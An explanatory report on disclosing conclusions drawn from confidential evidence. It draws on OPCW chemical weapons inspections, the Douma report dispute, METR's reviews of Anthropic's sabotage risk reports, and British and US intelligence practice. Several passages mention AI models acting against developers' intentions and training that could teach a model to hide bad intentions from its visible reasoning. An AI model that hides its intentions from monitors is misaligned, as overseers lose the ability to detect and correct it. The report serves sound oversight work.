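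Like the IAEA, the OPCW publishes general conclusions and gives governments more detail. But its published findings on a 2018 attack on the Syrian town of Douma led to years of dispute, because leaked documents showed that some of its own inspectors disagreed with them.

### What countries and companies declare

Many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both ink and mustard gas. The Convention therefore covers the civilian chemical industry as well as armies.

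The Chemical Weapons Convention lists the chemicals it controls in three schedules. According to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*, Schedule 1 includes nerve and blister agents, which have very few peaceful uses, while companies often make Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities. Each year, governments tell the OPCW about the production, use, import and export of these chemicals. They also declare plants that make other organic chemicals, because some could switch to making weapons.

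Inspectors then visit a sample of the declared sites. Chemical companies worry about these visits much as AI developers worry about assessors. An inspector checking that a plant isn't making nerve gas may also see a secret process that took the company years to develop.

### The Confidentiality Annex and the three levels

Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, which is part of the Convention, information is confidential if the country that supplied it says so, or if the Director-General judges that disclosure could damage the country concerned or the working of the Convention. The OPCW may publish general information about how the Convention is working, and anything about a particular country if that country agrees. It can release classified information only under procedures its members have approved.

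In its policy on confidentiality, the OPCW (2017) defines three levels by how much harm disclosure could do.

| Level | Harm from disclosure | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restricted | Some harm | General reports on inspection results, routine confidential letters |
| Protected | Substantial damage | Inspection reports, unpublished details of how a plant makes its products |
| Highly protected | Serious damage | Samples and their analysis, site plans, lists of customers and what each one bought |

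A country chooses the classification level of the information it supplies, and that level applies indefinitely unless the country sets a time limit. The OPCW can't lower the level without the country's written consent. If inspectors receive sensitive information with no classification level, they treat it as highly protected.

The European Medicines Agency can reject a company's claim that a passage is secret, but the OPCW has no such power over a country. OPCW policy does forbid countries from using confidentiality to hide a breach of the Convention. After consulting the country, inspectors can insist on including information relevant to compliance in their preliminary findings. A country therefore has much more control over what the public learns than over what inspectors conclude.

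The rules also limit how much secret information the OPCW holds. Inspectors can study photographs and plans at a plant and leave them locked up there. They may not record information they come across by chance that is unrelated to compliance.

An AI assessor could similarly read a developer's incident logs on the developer's own computers and take away only its findings. If someone later disputed a finding, however, the assessor would not have the evidence. It could keep a hash of each file it read to at least tell whether the developer had since altered the file.

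### What the public learns about inspections

In its annual report for 2024, the OPCW (2025) gives these figures for industry:

| Type of site | Open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 39% |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 18% |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 3% |
| Other chemical plants | 4,441 | 137 | 3% |

At that rate, inspectors would need about 32 years to visit every plant in the last row once. They recorded no "uncertainties" in 2024, but 11 of the 200 inspections raised issues that needed further attention. After 108 inspections, they recommended that the inspected country add information to its declarations.

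The report doesn't identify the plants or countries behind the 11 issues, but readers can still compare the number with earlier years. OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2018* (2019) gives 13 such inspections out of 241, so the share was a little over 5% in both years. Readers can't tell whether the same plants have issues repeatedly, or how serious a typical issue is, which could be anything from a missing form to a tonne of chemicals unaccounted for.

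When a listed chemical crosses a border, the exporting and importing countries should declare matching amounts. Of 807 transfers in 2023 that were large enough to declare, 567 (70%) showed discrepancies. Because the figures are pooled, the OPCW could report this without embarrassing any of the 89 countries involved, but each country could also assume that the others were at fault.

Member governments get the classified detail in a separate Verification Implementation Report. The Director-General said the public summary for 2018 was especially valuable to members with no representative in The Hague. Some governments evidently rely on the public version even though they are entitled to the classified one. An AI assessor that sends a restricted annex to 30 governments should likewise not assume that each has someone who can read and understand it.

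The annual report also lists eight countries that have declared chemical weapons: Albania, India, Iraq, Libya, Russia, Syria, the United States and "a State Party", which asked the OPCW to treat its name as highly protected. The anonymity has failed, since researchers and journalists have long identified the country as South Korea. The OPCW still can't print the name unless the country agrees.

### Investigations in Syria

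Syria joined the Convention in 2013, after a nerve gas attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and declared its chemical weapons so that they could be destroyed. The OPCW has since had separate teams working on three questions:

- The Declaration Assessment Team examines whether Syria declared everything.
- The Fact-Finding Mission examines whether someone used chemicals as a weapon in a particular incident.
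- The Investigation and Identification Team, which members agreed to set up in 2018, examines who was responsible.

The OPCW has published its conclusions about Syria's chemical weapons declaration while giving the analysis behind them to governments. In March 2018 it said publicly that it could not confirm that the declaration was accurate and complete, but put its technical analysis in a separate report to its Executive Council, a group of member governments. Its public annual report for 2024 says that only 7 of 26 issues with the declaration had been resolved by the end of that year. The report also quotes the conclusion of a restricted note word for word, so the public and governments read the same conclusion.

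The OPCW also discloses that restricted papers exist, so readers at least know there is material they haven't seen. For example, its *Report of the 109th Session of the Executive Council* (2025) gives the title, number and date of a restricted note on the team's work.

The OPCW publishes more about attacks. Its investigation reports describe the sites, the samples and the reasoning, but omit witnesses' names and identifying details, because witnesses or their relatives may live under the government they accuse. It also withholds the names of outside experts and some information about its methods. The Identification Team's public reports are redacted, and member governments can get a fuller, classified version. Syria and Russia, its ally during the war, are both members, so a witness's name wouldn't be safe in the classified version either.

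Both investigating teams ask whether there are "reasonable grounds" for a conclusion. International fact-finding bodies often use this standard, which is weaker than the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. The standard of reasonable grounds doesn't correspond to a particular probability, so readers can't tell whether investigators were fairly confident or almost certain.

A negative result is even harder to interpret. In 2024 the Fact-Finding Mission reported on three alleged attacks from 2017. In each case, it found the information "not sufficient to provide reasonable grounds" for determining that someone had used toxic chemicals as a weapon. That wording could mean that the evidence pointed the other way or that there was hardly any evidence.

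Countries can also influence which reports become public. In 2024 two laboratories separately found the tear gas CS in samples that Ukraine had collected near the front line. The OPCW published the full report at Ukraine's request. A country would have less reason to request publication if the findings did not support its complaint.

### The Douma report of March 2019

On 7 April 2018, during a government offensive against rebel-held Douma, dozens of people died in a block of flats. A yellow gas cylinder lay on the building's roof terrace, over a hole in the concrete. In another building, a similar cylinder lay on a bed in a room with a hole in its ceiling.

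If the cylinders had fallen from the air, the government had almost certainly dropped them, because the rebels had no aircraft. If someone had carried them there, the rebels might have staged the attack. The answer mattered well beyond Douma because the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian government sites a week after the attack.

Inspectors first reached the scene two weeks after the attack. In its interim report, in July 2018, the Fact-Finding Mission said it had found no sign of nerve agents in the samples but had found various chlorinated organic compounds. In its final report, on 1 March 2019, the mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon, and that the chemical was probably chlorine gas. Its mandate did not allow it to say who was responsible.

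Outside engineers had calculated for the mission that falling cylinders could have caused the damage. The mission thought it unlikely that an explosion had made the hole in the terrace, because it saw none of the fragments that an explosion would leave.

The mission acknowledged that it had no autopsies or samples from the dead, so it could not link their symptoms to a specific chemical. It also reported that some hospital staff thought their patients did not look like victims of a chemical attack.

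### The leaked assessment and the critics' case

In May 2019 a group of academics published a leaked engineering assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector who had been to Douma. Henderson had compared measurements from the scene with computer models of the impacts. He could not see how the cylinder on the bed had come through the hole above it with its valve intact, and he thought an explosive shell better explained the hole in the terrace. He concluded that someone had more probably placed both cylinders by hand.

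WikiLeaks published more documents from November 2019 onwards. In an email from June 2018, another inspector, Brendan Whelan, complained that an edited draft of the interim report misrepresented the evidence. He objected, among other things, that the draft didn't make clear how little of the chlorinated compounds the laboratories had found, in some cases only one or two parts per billion. Minutes of a meeting that month recorded that toxicologists saw no match between the victims' symptoms and chlorine. Critics pointed out that the final report did not mention this meeting.

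The critics argued that managers had overruled inspectors who knew the case and relied on unnamed outsiders who had never been to Douma. This was a serious complaint even for people who thought the government had dropped the cylinders, because nobody outside the OPCW could have learned of the disagreement from its reports.

Fernando Arias, then the Director-General, replied that Henderson's assessment pointed to who was responsible, which was outside the mission's mandate. The OPCW had therefore advised Henderson to give it to the new Identification Team. This explanation is only partly convincing. The claim that someone placed the cylinders by hand does suggest that the government was innocent, but the mission had published calculations supporting the claim that they fell from above, which also points to who was responsible because it suggests that the government was guilty.

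### The inquiry of February 2020

The OPCW had outside investigators look into whether staff had broken its confidentiality rules, and published the results in February 2020. The investigators found that Henderson and Whelan, whom they called Inspectors A and B, had both broken the rules.

The OPCW's main reply on the substance was that neither Henderson nor Whelan had seen all the evidence. It said Henderson had a minor supporting role and did not belong to the Fact-Finding Mission. Whelan had stayed in Damascus and left the organisation in August 2018, and the mission did most of its work in the next seven months. Arias stood by the conclusions. Henderson's supporters disputed the OPCW's account of his role, citing leaked documents that listed him among the mission's staff.

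The inquiry could not settle the argument about Douma because it examined how staff had handled information, not whether a falling cylinder could have made the hole. An inspector who broke a confidentiality rule could still be right about the engineering. In 2021 José Bustani, the OPCW's first Director-General, co-signed an open letter urging the organisation to hear all the inspectors who had worked on the case.

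### The attribution report of January 2023

The Identification Team published its own report on Douma in January 2023, after two years of work. It drew on 70 samples, 66 witness statements, satellite images, simulations of the cylinders' fall and models of how the gas spread. It found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the two cylinders, and that chlorine from one of them had killed 43 people, all of whom the team had identified.

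The team also investigated other explanations, including a staged attack, and found no solid evidence for them. Its calculations indicated very high chlorine concentrations inside the building, which would help explain why people collapsed so quickly. This partly answered the toxicologists' doubts.

This evidence is much stronger than what the Fact-Finding Mission had published, and it makes a government attack the much more likely explanation. But Syria and Russia rejected it, and it appeared almost five years after the event, when most people who followed the dispute had already chosen a side.

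### New evidence since the change of government

Bashar al-Assad's government, which had refused to let the Identification Team into Syria, fell in December 2024. In March 2025 the OPCW (2025) reported that the new government had promised OPCW investigators unfettered access. By March 2026 the OPCW had visited more than 20 locations, interviewed former chemical weapons experts and collected 19 samples and over 6,000 documents, according to Rev's transcript, *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026). The government had also handed over 34 sealed boxes of papers.

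The clearest result so far came in May 2026, when the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of chemical bombs and rockets that Syria had not declared, according to Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). The OPCW had therefore been right to refuse for years to call Syria's declaration complete, although the public could see little of its evidence. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reports that Syria had destroyed at least 42 of the bombs by September.

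These finds confirm that Assad's government hid chemical weapons, but they reveal little about Douma, where the evidence concerned two industrial gas cylinders. Testimony from medical workers in Douma is more relevant. In January 2025 they told the news agency AFP that Assad's security services had pressured them into denying the attack. If that is true, the hospital staff's doubts that the Fact-Finding Mission had reported and critics had cited deserve less weight.

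Witnesses may also feel pressure to please the new government, which has its own reasons to blame Assad. Military records from 2018 would be better evidence, because the people who wrote them didn't know who would later read them. The UK government's *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties* notes that the OPCW will keep working to identify who carried out numerous attacks in Syria. That work is likely to be slow. In March 2026 the OPCW (2026) called Syria its most complex and resource-intensive case.

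### What readers could check

Readers could check the Douma findings more fully than most findings that rest on confidential evidence. Photographs and videos of the cylinders and the holes were public, and the Fact-Finding Mission had summarised its engineers' calculations and listed the chemicals in its samples. This let outside researchers model the impacts themselves, and some did, though they came to different conclusions.

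They could not read the witness statements or the engineers' full reports, and they did not know how much of each chlorinated compound the laboratories had found. The OPCW had good reason to protect witnesses, but it is harder to see who would have been at risk if it had published the amounts of chemicals in a piece of wood or concrete. Its policy lists sample analysis results among the things it might classify as highly protected, which makes much more sense for a working factory than for a bombed building.

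Publishing the amounts would have let chemists argue about the same numbers, though it would not have settled the matter. Chlorine gas disperses quickly, so small traces might be all that remained after two weeks, but they could also have come from ordinary sources such as bleach.

### Whether to publish internal disagreement

The OPCW could have included Henderson's view in the March 2019 report and explained why it disagreed. The report already considered an explosion as the cause of the hole and gave a reason for doubting it, but readers didn't know that one of the OPCW's own inspectors favoured that explanation. When they found out from a leak, it looked as if the organisation had something to hide.

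There are real arguments against this. Syria and Russia would have quoted the dissent and ignored the reply. Readers might also have given one inspector's view as much weight as the mission's, even though he hadn't seen all the evidence. Staff may stop writing down their doubts if they expect the public to read them. The OPCW also reasonably notes in its policy that a draft report can be more sensitive than the final version.

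Syria and Russia quoted the dissent anyway, and the leak drew more attention to it than a page in the report would have. In 2012, the US biosecurity board had published both sides of a divided vote on bird flu research without naming who held which view. The OPCW would probably have been better off doing something similar. That would not have persuaded Assad's government, but it would have given other readers less reason to suspect a cover-up.

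An AI assessor can decide how to handle dissent before it has any results. It could let anyone who disagrees with a finding they worked on see the rest of the evidence. If they still disagree, they could submit a short objection, which the assessor would publish with a reply. The assessor would have to remove confidential details from the objection, as it does from the finding.

Suppose the assessor tests C with 1,000 harmful requests in year 2 and counts 340 failures, which puts C above the 25% line. One tester thinks the graders counted many harmless answers as failures. The tester would have to be right about at least 91 answers to bring C below the line. Publishing that number would be very useful to readers, but they could add it to 249, the highest count below the line, and recover C's confidential result of 340. The assessor can instead state whether the verdict would change if the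 tester were right about every disputed answer.

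## Telling readers what was withheld and whether it matters

A materiality statement tells readers whether the withheld material would change the published conclusion. For example, an assessor can say whether a disputed count would change its verdict without printing the count, and it can do the same for anything else it withholds. Other notes about secrecy are more common and are easy to mistake for materiality statements.

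| Note | Example | What readers still don't know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count of redactions | "We removed five passages." | Whether any of them mattered |
| Reason for each redaction | "Passage 3 is a trade secret." | Whether passage 3 mattered |
| Confidence rating | "We have moderate confidence in this finding." | Whether the published evidence alone would justify the same confidence |
| Materiality statement | "The published evidence supports this finding without the five passages." | What the passages contain |

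METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) addresses both what was withheld and whether it mattered. Anthropic had redacted five passages from a report on its model Claude Opus 4.6, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR checked these reasons and found that one of the four passages contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive. It would have described the fifth redaction as also protecting Anthropic's operational security. METR also stated that the redacted information had not greatly influenced its conclusions, which readers could not have inferred from the number of redactions or the reasons given for them.

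When an assessor considers whether withheld evidence "would change the conclusion", it should start from the conclusion a careful reader would draw from the published evidence alone, because its own conclusion already takes the withheld evidence into account. Suppose the assessor announces that C is above the 25% line but withholds the score of 34%. Anyone who saw the score would agree, but without it readers have only the assessor's word. The assessor should therefore say whether the published evidence supports the conclusion, is too thin to support it, or points the other way.

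### METR's review of the pilot report

In October 2025 Anthropic published a trial version of this kind of report, together with an internal review and a review by METR. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own, against the company's intentions, in ways that contributed substantially to a catastrophe.

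According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR both the full and redacted versions of the report, so METR could compare them. METR also saw an unredacted draft of the internal review, samples of data from earlier tests of the models' behaviour, and the evidence Anthropic had used to conclude that Claude Opus 4 was below one of Anthropic's capability thresholds.

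Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the scope, reasons and materiality of the redactions, and on the balance between secrecy and the public interest. METR found the redactions small and justified, and confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred, so readers could trust that the rest of the text had not been altered.

Only one group of redactions was material. It covered how much more computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model, and how Opus 4 differed from Opus 4.1. METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold these details but recommended summarising them, and the final report included a summary. A justified redaction can still remove important information, but a reader told only that it was justified might assume that the information was unimportant.

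METR tried to mark each place where it relied on non-public evidence. For example, it agreed "based on redacted information shared with us" that the low risk also applied to Opus 4.1, so readers can see that they can't check that claim as well as the rest.

METR also described what it had taken on trust. It couldn't directly verify the computing estimates. It had asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions about the model, and published the list but not the answers. To test those answers, it got permission to interview employees who hadn't seen them, but it had interviewed only one before publishing.

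One of Anthropic's answers turned out to be doubtful. Developers can read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but training can teach the model to keep bad intentions out of that text. Anthropic first told METR that there had been negligible training pressure of this kind. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. But METR followed up on only five topics, so it could easily have missed a similar mistake in one of the other answers.

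In 2026 METR paired private reports for Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI with one public report on the whole industry, according to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR.

### When the assessor hasn't seen everything

An assessor may state that nothing withheld would change its conclusion. Readers can rely on this only if the assessor saw all the relevant evidence, was free to say the opposite, and has told them how large a shift in the conclusion would count as a change.

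An assessor may not see everything even if the developer hides nothing. Anthropic runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in these filters that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap in August 2026. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company hadn't noticed the gap earlier and revised a past risk rating because of it. A reviewer who had read every document Anthropic held on these filters in December 2025 could have honestly but wrongly written that nothing withheld would change the conclusion.

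Closer access helps assessors learn what the developer already knows. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving access like an employee's, with the aim of letting evaluators understand the company's systems as well as the company does. An assessor still has to run its own tests to find gaps the company has missed.

The statement may also cover less than readers think. In its review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR noted that Anthropic had privately told it various things that did not appear in the report, even as redactions, and that it had not reviewed whether Anthropic should have included them. One private explanation led METR to drop an objection, and another led it to downgrade an objection from significant to minor. METR marked both places. If it had reported only on the five redactions, readers would not have known that other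 unpublished information had changed the review.

A count of zero redactions can mislead in the same way. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had no specific redactions to comment on, although the report relied heavily on non-public evidence. An assessor should therefore write "nothing that we saw and withheld", and list what it asked for and didn't get.

### When the assessor isn't free to disagree

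In November 2024 the research institute Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. OpenAI had paid for the work and had access to many of the problems. Epoch AI's contract kept it from saying so until about the time OpenAI announced a record score on the test in December. Readers in November saw no mention of OpenAI and could not tell that a contract was the reason.

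A materiality statement is worthless if the contract lets the developer insist that the report call the withheld evidence immaterial. Suppose withheld evidence matters in three reports out of ten. An assessor free to decide would write "it would not change our conclusion" in the other seven. If the developer can insist on that sentence, it appears in all ten, and readers cannot tell which reports are affected. If the developer can only delete an unfavourable statement, the sentence appears in seven reports and the other three contain no statement. Readers can then infer that the withheld evidence matters in those three, as long as they know that every report should have a statement.

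Anthropic checked METR's 2025 review under a non-disclosure agreement and changed nothing. METR had an informal understanding that the check was meant to catch leaks rather than to approve its conclusions. By November 2026 the terms were more explicit. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

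METR used that right to report that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. It included a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, and added that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they protected.

Pressure can also be less formal. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that it takes no payment for this work, though companies have given it access and free use of their models. An assessor that needs access again next year has some reason to word its criticism gently. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post by someone who had just run an assessment of several AI companies, complains that evaluators have to justify in advance each piece of information they want to publish. An evaluator who tires of doing this may stop asking to publish the less important details.

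### When nobody has defined "material"

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described the boost that AI gave its research as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where it gave a central estimate of just under two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

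The withheld text would not have reversed the verdict, because the best estimate was still below two. If only a reversal makes withheld text material, this text wasn't material. But a reader who assumes the estimate was 1.3 will worry much less than one who assumes it was 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

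Financial auditors count an error as material if it could reasonably be expected to influence decisions people make using the accounts. They often start from about 5% of pre-tax profit and adjust. An AI assessor could likewise call withheld information material if it would reverse a verdict, change the stated confidence, or show that a result was within five percentage points of a threshold. By that standard, B's 24% is material in year 2, even though the verdict "below 25%" is correct.

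Even when an assessor says that the withheld evidence matters, readers have to rely on the assessor's judgement. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that nobody can develop safety standards this way, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might escape human control. METR's own account supports this, since METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. For such evidence, a second assessor who read the same files would probably help readers more than a longer statement from the first.

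### The gist of secret evidence

British courts have faced a harder version of this problem, in which suspects couldn't see the evidence used against them. From 2005 the government could place terrorism suspects under control orders, which restricted their movements and contacts without a criminal trial. A judge reviewed the secret evidence, and a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate argued the suspect's side. After reading the evidence, the advocate generally couldn't discuss the case with the suspect.

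In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)* (June 2009), the House of Lords ruled that this wasn't enough. The suspect must learn enough about the allegations to give the advocate effective instructions. The government may keep its sources and the details secret. But if it discloses only general assertions and its case depends decisively on secret evidence, the hearing is unfair, however strong that evidence is. Lawyers call the required summary the gist.

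The Court of Appeal had reasoned that a hearing could be fair without disclosure to the suspect if the judge was sure that nothing the suspect might say would make a difference. This is very close to a materiality statement. The Lords rejected the argument, partly because a judge often can't be sure of that before hearing the suspect's answer. An assessor that has heard only from an accuser often can't be sure that a reply would make no difference either.

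Suppose a former employee tells the assessor in confidence that D switched off its monitoring of some large customers' accounts for three weeks. D cannot respond to a finding as vague as "D's monitoring has weaknesses". If the assessor instead writes "D did not monitor some accounts for part of the spring", D can check its records and perhaps show that another system covered those accounts. But if only two people at D knew about the gap, even that sentence could expose the source, and the assessor has to choose between disclosing enough for D to answer and dropping the allegation. The British government had the same choice after the ruling, and lifted the orders on AF and another man rather than disclose more.

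In 2011 the UK Supreme Court held that the duty did not apply to an immigration officer who was suing for discrimination after losing his security clearance, since his liberty wasn't at stake. A developer facing a bad report has an even weaker claim to it, so an assessor's reason for adopting the rule would be that it leads to fewer mistakes.

### How US intelligence analysts describe their sources

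A gist gives an accused party something to answer, but other readers need to know how good the hidden evidence is. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for US intelligence analysis, requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, explain what makes their judgements uncertain, and separate information from their own assumptions. They should also explain how a judgement differs from earlier ones.

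The October 2002 US estimate of Iraq's weapons claimed that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. This claim rested largely on what one informant, code-named Curveball, had told German intelligence, and he had made the story up. The estimate could have warned readers without identifying him by noting that the claim depended mainly on one person whom American analysts hadn't interviewed.

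Directive 203 also ties words to probabilities. "Likely" means 55–80%, and "very likely" means 80–95%. Confidence is a separate judgment about the strength of the evidence and reasoning. Analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers mix them up. If B's model helps with 24 of 100 harmful requests, the assessor could write that B's true rate is likely to be below 25%. In the next sentence, the assessor could add that its confidence is low because B chose which model to submit.

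These descriptions come from the same people who drew the conclusion, so they don't replace an outside check. But they let readers see whether a finding is based on the assessor's own tests or on a developer's answers to a questionnaire, which a materiality statement alone would not.

### Notes that a pooled report can carry

In year 2 of the invented example, the assessor could add this note to its report:

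> Four developers contributed. Since last year, one contributor has left and one has joined. We removed 8% of the text, 6% at developers' request and 2% because it was hazardous. The threshold for safeguard failures is still 25%. One of our testers disagreed with a finding, and we print the objection with our reply.

None of this reveals a score, but each sentence could identify a developer in the wrong circumstances.

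The number of contributors identifies them all if only that many companies could have taken part. Giving the number for a single chapter is riskier. If the assessor writes that three of the four shared their incident logs, and A, B and C have each said publicly that they did, readers know that E refused. With unreleased models, even a count of one can reveal too much. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) places the name of the developer it is working with among its most restricted information, and if only one company is about to release a model that month, the phrase "one developer" identifies it.

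Reporting that contributors have joined or left helps readers avoid mistaking a change of contributors for a trend. Readers can identify D from the note if D has announced that it no longer trains frontier models, and E if it is the only new company in the field. The assessor should then check again whether anyone could use the published averages to work out either company's rate.

A report can safely give the share of text removed as a single total if at least three developers asked for cuts. If only one did, the total describes that developer alone, and if two did, each can subtract its own share to find the other's. Naming the kind of body that asked for a cut can also identify a company. For example, "at a government's request" points to a particular developer if it is the only contributor with military contracts. The European Medicines Agency, by contrast, can publish a company's anonymisation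 report in full because everyone already knows whose medicine it concerns.

A note on a changed threshold can reveal roughly what a developer's result was. If the assessor applied both the old threshold of 25% and the new one of 35% to year 2, readers would learn that one developer's result was between them. If the assessor had already named C for missing the 25% target, they would know it was C. Explaining the change can reveal just as much. If the assessor writes "We raised the threshold for models with open weights" and only one contributor has such a model, readers can identify that contributor.

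Dissent is safest to publish when it concerns the method, such as how the graders counted harmless answers. An objection about one model can identify its developer if outsiders know which tester worked on which company's models. An objection from a contributor is riskier, because if a developer disputes the finding that one developer was above the line, everyone will guess that it was the one. US intelligence agencies could be more open in their January 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election. The public version named the CIA and the FBI as having high confidence that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, and the National Security Agency as having only moderate confidence.
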